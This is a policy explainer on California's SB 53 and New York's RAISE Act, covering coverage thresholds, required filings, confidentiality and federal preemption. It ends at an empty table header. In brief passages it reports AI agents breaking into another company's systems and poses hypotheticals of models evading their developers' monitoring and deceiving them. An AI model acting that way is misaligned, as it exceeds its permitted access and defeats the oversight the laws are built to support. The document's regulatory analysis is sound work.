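# What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tell state governments about frontier AI developers

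## What are the two laws, and which companies do they cover?

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York have both passed laws about the companies that build them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to put in writing how they deal with the risk of very large accidents and misuse, follow what they have written, publish some of their findings, send others to the state in confidence, and report certain incidents. Neither law requires a model to get state approval or meet a set level of safety.

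### From a veto to two matching laws

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, although a smaller model in a dangerous setting might do as much harm, and he asked a group of academics for advice on an alternative. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers devise their own safety practices and disclose what they do, and outsiders have some means of checking, such as independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

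Wiener built SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It is weaker than the slogan on independent evaluation, because a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they took part in testing a model, but does not have to hire any. The law also keeps the feature Newsom had criticised, a threshold based on the size of the training run. Legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

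New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a reprint of an alert by the law firm Wiley. By then, she and the legislature had agreed to amend it. The amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March.

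The December 2025 version of the RAISE Act never took effect, but summaries from that winter still describe it, and it differs enough from the later version to mislead readers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million and were made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Its central term was "critical harm", which had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Developers had to test each model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

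Senate Bill 8828, the amending bill, repealed that text entirely and replaced it with definitions and duties that mostly repeat California's word for word. It removed the cost thresholds, the clause on distillation, and the compulsory test for unreasonable risk. Instead of applying that test, a company must describe, and then follow, its own process for reviewing risks before it deploys a model. New York kept some provisions of its own, including a shorter deadline for incident reports, higher penalties for repeat violations, and a registration requirement.

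### The thresholds

Both laws define a *foundation model* as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic calculations). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by reward) or other material modification, so a model can become a frontier model through further training.

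A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to. A developer is therefore covered during the training run if it intends to use the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model. The definition counts the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a firm that slightly adjusts another company's finished model seems not to be covered. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that merely buying and using an AI product does not make a business covered either. A small model distilled from a frontier model is a harder case. If the distillation itself took less than 10^26 operations, the new model is probably not a frontier model under the final text of either law, even if it can do much of what the original can.

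A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Google DeepMind's total, for instance, includes the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. Investment is not revenue, so an independent start-up could spend billions from investors on a training run far above 10^26 operations and still not be "large". Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in March does not become "large" until the following January.

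Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a model, must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

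### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The other definition on which both laws depend is that of *catastrophic risk*, since it fixes the subject of nearly everything a company has to write. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states use the same one. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in a disaster of a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

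- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, but not from unlawful federal activity or anything a state or foreign government does. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to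 the harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of shares does not count as loss of property.

The word "use" in the definition means that it covers models a company runs internally and never releases. The condition about human oversight narrows the second item considerably. If a model breaks into a bank's systems unsupervised and steals $2 billion, the incident counts. The same $2 billion theft appears to fit none of the three kinds if an employee of the developer directs it step by step, because a human is supervising and the model is obeying its user, unless one argues that the model left the company's control when it obeyed a rogue employee. Help with a biological weapon counts whether or not a person is in charge, because that item has no oversight condition.

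The phrase "single incident" has a similar effect. Ten thousand separate frauds committed with a model's help could cause more than $1 billion in damage without any one of them reaching the threshold.

### Which companies, and which models

Neither state had an official list of covered companies in early December 2026. SB 53 does not require companies to register, and it does not provide for a list. Each company works out for itself whether it is covered, based on figures for computing power and revenue. Outsiders can usually only estimate the computing power, and privately held companies need not publish their revenue. National Law Review advises developers to record their reasoning in a "coverage memorandum", which would be an internal document.

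The California Legislature seems to have expected problems with its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

Once New York's act takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current *disclosure statement*, a filing that gives its identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The New York State Senate directed the office that receives these statements to publish the names of the companies that have filed. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers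 that must register by 1 January 2027. The published list will show only companies that have filed, so it may omit some that are required to.

The best evidence of which companies California's law covers is what the companies have said. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 and presented it as its framework under SB 53. Google, Meta and xAI train models of the same class and belong to corporate groups with revenue well above $500 million, so both laws very probably cover them, but that is an inference from their size.

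New York's act, unlike California's, covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. This limit applies to the model rather than the company, so a company headquartered in San Francisco is not exempt, and any model on general sale in the United States will have users in New York. It is less certain whether the act covers models that a company keeps to itself. If engineers in a Manhattan office use an unreleased model every day, it is presumably "operating" partly in New York, although the act does not define the word. A model that is trained and run entirely in other states, and that nobody in New York uses, appears to fall outside the act, in which case the state would have no right under the act to information about it. The act also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state for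 their academic research.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The RAISE Act has no such exception.

### What a covered company has to produce

Developers provide the information in four kinds of document. The *frontier AI framework* is a public document in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow it. The *transparency report* is a public account of one model, due by the time the developer deploys the model (roughly, makes it available for outsiders to use). The *internal-use summary* is a confidential summary of any assessment a large frontier developer has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It is due every three months unless the company has another schedule. The *critical safety incident report*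 is a notice to the state that one of four defined kinds of event has occurred, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model.

### Do the laws stand?

Both laws still stood in early December 2026, after a year of federal efforts to displace state AI laws. SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was a few weeks from taking effect. Under the doctrine of *preemption*, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it or that Congress meant to replace. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

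The campaign began on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against "50 discordant" state standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. According to a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force could argue, for instance, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. But an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* concludes that creating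 the task force is not enough to displace any state law or change what companies must do.

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though a case could have escaped wide notice. The litigation so far has been over Colorado's law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

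The Colorado arguments would apply only in part to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Justice Department's complaint was about discrimination, which neither law covers. xAI claimed that Colorado compelled it to speak on contentious public issues. That claim is easier to imagine in a suit against these two laws, which consist largely of publication requirements, but no court has tested it against them.

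In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to preempt state AI laws over the year was a statute.

Congress, unlike the agencies, could override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A year later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the bill's section 9(b), which would bar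 states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. Two of those areas are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

That threat has since receded. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. If Congress allowed two weeks for reporting an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably still apply. It is unclear who would judge whether a whole state law is "more protective", and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month,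 and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Change may come sooner from the states. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said she was looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that she suggested New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Some additions would not need a new law, because the New York State Senate gave the office that administers the act power to consider further reporting requirements by regulation. These could include requiring companies to send their frameworks to the state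 and to provide follow-up information after an incident.

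## Which state offices receive the information, when, and who else may see it?

A large frontier developer that does business in both states must produce six kinds of document. It publishes two of them on its website and sends others to a state office: the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, and an office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York. If lives are at risk, it must also warn the police or a similar authority. The requirements in the New York column apply from 1 January 2027.

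| Document | Who produces it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Company's website. Review at least once a year; publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Company's website, no later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Same |
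| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | DFS office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering the incident | DFS office, within 72 hours of determining, or having facts enough to believe, that an incident occurred |
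| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | None | DFS office, by 1 January 2027, then at least every two years |

Neither law requires companies to send the state their frameworks or transparency reports. Officials must read them on the company's website, with the same redactions the public sees. A company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years, but neither law requires it to give that text to the state. A company also does not have to keep old versions online, so an official who wants to compare this year's framework with last year's needs to have saved a copy. The DFS office could use its rulemaking power to require copies, but SB 53 gives Cal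 OES no such power.

If a developer discovers on 1 February 2027 that one of its models has caused a critical safety incident, it must report the incident to New York within 72 hours, by 4 February, and to California within 15 days, by 16 February. If people are still in danger, it must also warn a suitable authority, not necessarily either state office, by 2 February. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), under New York's guidance this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. California's law has nearly the same wording, so the 15-day report is presumably still due there.

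The two states also differ in who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries. In California, a company that wants to file less often than every three months only has to choose a "reasonable" schedule and tell Cal OES in writing. In New York, it has to ask the state office, which can refuse.

### California's portal

Cal OES, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies, handles AI filings through its cybersecurity unit. The unit's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

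SB 53 requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. It must also provide a way to submit the internal-use summaries and keep them secure, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require it to review them. The same is true in New York.

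Cal OES does not appear to have published how many filings it has received, although budget papers or testimony to the legislature could include a figure. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all large frontier developers, and each filed every three months, Cal OES would have received roughly 15 summaries by the end of September 2026. The true number could be much lower, because a company can set a slower schedule and only has to summarise assessments it has made.

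There is also little information about the resources behind the portal. The legislature's record marks SB 53 as containing no appropriation, so the money has to come from Cal OES's general budget or a later funding decision. Cal OES gives no staff numbers on its page. At least one person there has a background in the subject. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES, although the report's author list does not give his role there. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California faces at the start of implementation. It was written in November, more than ten months after the law took effect, which suggests that the state had not yet decided how to sort urgent reports from minor ones.

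SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal standard, and does follow it, then counts as complying with California's incident rules. New York has a similar provision but also requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a designation by Cal OES could stop the state from receiving incident reports that it now gets.

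### New York's office

The DFS office is officially the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, whose department supervises banks and insurers. Governor Hochul plans a wider role for DIGIT than the RAISE Act gives it. *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a summer 2026 release from the New York Governor's Office, describes it as a central body for digital safety and technology governance that will begin with frontier developers.

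Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Spangler reports that Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and more full-time staff were due to join them. The state does not appear to have announced how many will join or what the office will cost.

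Large frontier developers will pay for the office's work on the act. DFS is to divide the operating costs among them "in pro rata shares", but the legislature did not specify whether that means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. If a company failed to register, the others would pay more, at least until DFS recovered the money, so they have a small incentive to report an unregistered competitor.

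The DFS office also has a general power to make rules for carrying out the act. The instructions that National Law Review describes are guidance, and formal regulations would be a separate step. Under the guidance, companies should file each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, a limit that is not in the act. The summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

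### What a company must disclose to register

To register in New York, a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026. The required contents are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the text of Senate Bill 8828, and the fields on owners and contacts are the same in the codified law, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A developer must give:

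- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State;
- if it or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who formerly held such a stake in the preceding five years;
- if it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more of the developer;
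- the names and contact details of three people who will receive inquiries from the DFS office and other government bodies.

A *beneficial owner* is the person who benefits from owning shares, even if they are registered in another name. For a private company, the 5% rule should reveal the main investors and any founder with a substantial stake. The 50% rule will reveal much less. Google's statement, for example, would presumably name Alphabet as its owner but none of Alphabet's shareholders. Federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes, so officials can find many of the missing names there. But the 50% rule may still miss someone who controls a company through special voting shares while owning a minority of its stock, as Mark Zuckerberg has long done at Meta, because the act refers to a 50% "interest" without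 specifying whether that includes voting power.

These fields are the minimum, and the DFS office may require more. The act does not require the names of directors or the chief executive, a list of the company's models, or the computing power it has used. An official with a completed statement would know who owns much of a private laboratory and whom to call, but not necessarily who runs it or what it is building.

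A company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the information in the statement materially changes. A private company that raises money often might have to file much more frequently, since a new investor with a 6% stake would belong on the list of owners.

The rule against operating in New York without a current statement also applies to a company that has not paid its share of the costs, but the stated penalty is small. After notice and a hearing, the DFS office can impose $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general might seek up to $1 million more for a first violation by arguing that the company failed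 to transmit a required document. The act does not expressly authorize an order to stop running the model. Infobae reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would deal with companies that do not register.

The act also does not define "large frontier model", even though its penalty clause applies to anyone who operates one. The intended meaning is clear enough from the rest of the section.

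The public will at least see a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of their contacts. The act neither requires nor forbids the office to publish owners' names. The specific exemption from public-records requests does not mention disclosure statements, so anyone could request the ownership lists. To refuse, the office would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets.

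### What the public can request

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and both set out to do the same for internal-use summaries. California also exempts reports from employees. Its legislators exempted these documents because, according to the act's findings, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemptions concern requests from the public, and neither act mentions subpoenas, so a court could perhaps still order someone to produce a filing as evidence in a lawsuit.

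Both laws also limit which staff within the offices may see the summaries. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know". New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and allows access to staff "authorized to know the information". New York's test is easier to meet because a manager can satisfy it by authorising someone.

New York's exemption for the summaries appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Section 1421 deals with documents that companies publish, and it mentions internal use only as one of the topics that a framework must cover. The mistake probably came from copying California's law. That law puts the duty to send summaries in the same section as the duties to publish frameworks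 and transparency reports, and its exemption correctly cites that section. New York's drafters moved the duty to send summaries into the next section and seem not to have updated the reference.

A journalist or campaign group could therefore argue that the summaries have no specific exemption, but the argument would probably fail, even though New York courts read exemptions from the state's Freedom of Information Law narrowly. Companies file no internal-use reports under section 1421, so a literal reading would leave this part of the exemption with nothing to protect, and courts usually avoid such readings. The New York State Senate also directed the office to set up a way for companies to submit the summaries "confidentially". If the specific exemption did not apply, the office could still use the general ones for trade secrets and public safety. The legislature could remove the doubt by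 correcting the section number.

### Which other officials can see the filings

California's sharing clause covers less than New York's. It allows Cal OES or the attorney general to send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but it does not mention internal-use summaries. New York's clause allows the DFS office, at its discretion, to send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities".

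SB 53's silence on whether Cal OES may share the summaries with other offices can be read in two ways. Under a common rule of interpretation, legislators who list some things and omit another meant to exclude it. That rule suggests Cal OES may not share them, and the strict limit on access to the summaries supports this reading. On the other hand, SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES to share a summary, and it limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know" without requiring that they work for Cal OES. A lawyer in the attorney general's office who was investigating the company might qualify.

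The uncertainty could keep Cal OES from asking a federal agency with technical expertise to look at a summary. Suppose a summary shows that a company's unreleased model has repeatedly got around the company's monitoring, in ways that do not amount to a critical safety incident. SB 53 clearly allows Cal OES to send incident reports to federal agencies, but a cautious official might conclude that the law does not allow the same for summaries. In New York, the DFS office could send the summary the same day.

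New York's wording would also let its office share a summary with Cal OES, because "other governmental entities" is not limited to bodies in New York. Cal OES probably could not share its information with New York's office. Even for incident reports, California's phrase "appropriate state agencies" most likely means California agencies.

California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security before they share any information, while New York's DFS office "may consider" them. But the DFS office must consider whether to send a report or summary to the state's attorney general, who will have a specialist team to receive it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new unit for AI safety enforcement, which was announced on 17 November and was still hiring. SB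 53 doesn't tell officials to consider sending reports to California's attorney general, although only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties.

A filing remains exempt from New York's public-records law after the DFS office sends it to another government body, but the exemption binds only bodies subject to New York law. A copy held by a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, including one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

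New York has also enlisted outside experts who could use the filings if they were able to see them. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, is to test AI systems independently and help the DFS office review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Binghamton is part of the state university system, so the centre might count as a governmental entity to which the office could send confidential filings, though the act does not require the office to send them.

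### The annual reports

The public will learn about confidential incident reports mainly through an annual report from each state. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last report. The law does not set 1 January as the due date, so the first report could arrive later in the year. California's attorney general must produce a separate annual report on what employees have disclosed.

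The DFS office has the same duty from 1 January 2028. It must send its report to the governor, the leaders of both chambers and the senior members of two technology committees. WRFA describes the report as public. An incident that a developer reported in February 2027 might therefore first appear in either state's report in early 2028, as part of a total.

New York's report will cover more than California's. It must include the office's recommended changes to the act and any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use that second requirement to describe, in general terms, what it has learned from internal-use summaries. Cal OES has to report only on incidents, so it does not have to tell the public anything about the summaries, including how many it received.

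It will be difficult to keep the reports anonymous because there are so few companies. Suppose Cal OES reports that it reviewed one incident in 2026, in which a model deceived its developer during internal use. If only one company had publicly described such an episode, most readers would connect the two. Competitors could infer more from their own filings. If the total were two, a company that had filed one report would know that another developer had filed the other. Statistical agencies deal with this problem by withholding figures based on very few respondents, but neither state has set a minimum. Officials may have to choose between a report too general to be of much use and one that effectively names the company. In both states, they must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

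A total of zero would raise no such difficulty, and it is a real possibility for California's first report. SB 53 did not cover the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Wiener has called that a mistake. If Cal OES does report zero, readers will know that it reviewed no critical safety incidents in the period, but not whether none occurred or a developer failed to report one.

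## What do the published safety frameworks tell a state?

State officials can learn from a published framework which dangers a company has decided to look for, what it has promised to do about them, and how much freedom it has kept. They can't learn whether the promised measures are enough, because neither law sets a level of safety to compare them with. Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the oldest from 2023.

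### The ten matters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten matters that a framework must address, and New York has the same ten. They fall into six groups:

- **Thresholds and mitigations (three matters).** How the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations (safeguards that reduce the risk), and how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally".
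- **Outside assessment (one).** How it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
- **Security (one).** How it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".
- **Incidents (one).** How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
- **Governance (three).** How it draws on national, international and industry standards, when it revises the framework, and how it makes sure that staff carry the framework out.
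- **Internal use (one).** How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The published frameworks are standardized only in the topics they cover, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes them as "standardized safety frameworks". Neither law prescribes a format, a set of tests or a unit for measuring risk, so an official can compare two companies' promises but not the risk that would remain if the companies kept them.

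The item on security mentions internal parties, so a framework that deals only with outside hackers, and not the company's own staff, would be incomplete. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. But the item sets no minimum, such as a rule that two people must approve every copy. It also covers only modification and transfer, so a framework doesn't have to explain what stops employees from misusing a model they are allowed to run.

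### A duty to keep one's own promises

Suppose one company writes in its framework that it will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards, and a competitor writes that it may consult outside experts as appropriate. Both then release such a model after a single in-house test. The first company has broken its framework and risks a civil penalty. The competitor has probably complied with its own, although it took the same safety risk.

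Both laws define a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no mitigations would presumably not qualify. Beyond that, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter as written. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign it must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. According to the institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025), they must also give their models "adequate" cybersecurity protection. A regulator can therefore dispute whether a signatory's protection is adequate, while a California official can only ask whether the company has described its protection and done what it described.

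This arrangement gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a vague promise is hard to break. The frameworks were already vague before the laws existed, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies it covered used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development. It also notes that what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53 is legally unclear. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance.

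New York's wording leaves developers less room to be vague. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company could perhaps satisfy California's requirement on outside assessment by writing that it decides case by case whether to involve outside testers. In New York, it would probably have to explain how it decides and what access the testers get.

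The New York legislature did not define "in detail", but the DFS office could do so by regulation. Cal OES has no such power, although Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces as it starts to carry out SB 53. New York may settle the question for both states, because most companies will probably publish one framework for the whole country, and from 1 January 2027 that framework will have to meet New York's stricter wording.

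### Which document is the legal one?

To hold a company to its framework, an official has to know which document it is. Anthropic has published its much better known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023, and in December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said at the time that the new framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet set out how it would comply with SB 53.

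OpenAI later made a similar division. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). It applies the relevant parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. SB 53 had already been in force for almost five months, so if OpenAI was complying during that time, it must have relied on something else, most likely the Preparedness Framework.

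Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each had one main framework in late 2025, and those documents or their successors presumably serve as their frameworks under California's SB 53.

When a company has two documents, the state can enforce only the one written to comply with the law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the RSP, it would not have broken its framework under SB 53. The same would be true of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, except for any parts that the newer document makes binding by reference. Both states still forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements in its voluntary documents. But a promise that the company made sincerely and later dropped is not a false statement.

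A company can have innocent reasons for keeping a separate legal document. It can experiment more freely in a voluntary policy if a failed experiment does not lead to a lawsuit, and Anthropic says it wants the RSP to reflect what it thinks best practice should be. But with separate documents, the state may be unable to enforce a company's most ambitious promises.

### How specific are the promises?

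Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, produced the fullest scoring of frameworks. They marked the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers accept that the low scores partly reflect judging a young industry by the standards of nuclear power. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

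The frameworks are weakest for a state official on risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so an official cannot tell when a company has failed to keep risk at an acceptable level. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already thought of. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

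Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that a company may not do what it has written. They published in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they probably scored Anthropic's RSP rather than its new legal framework.

A more recent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. One area, safety frameworks, covers how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The experts used their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows those grades beside the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published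 the previous December. It also shows what the five leading American developers have committed to on three matters and, where the institute has commented, how specific the commitments are. A dash means the institute's summary has no finding.

| Company | Framework grade, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | Capability thresholds | Internal use | Protecting weights from insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
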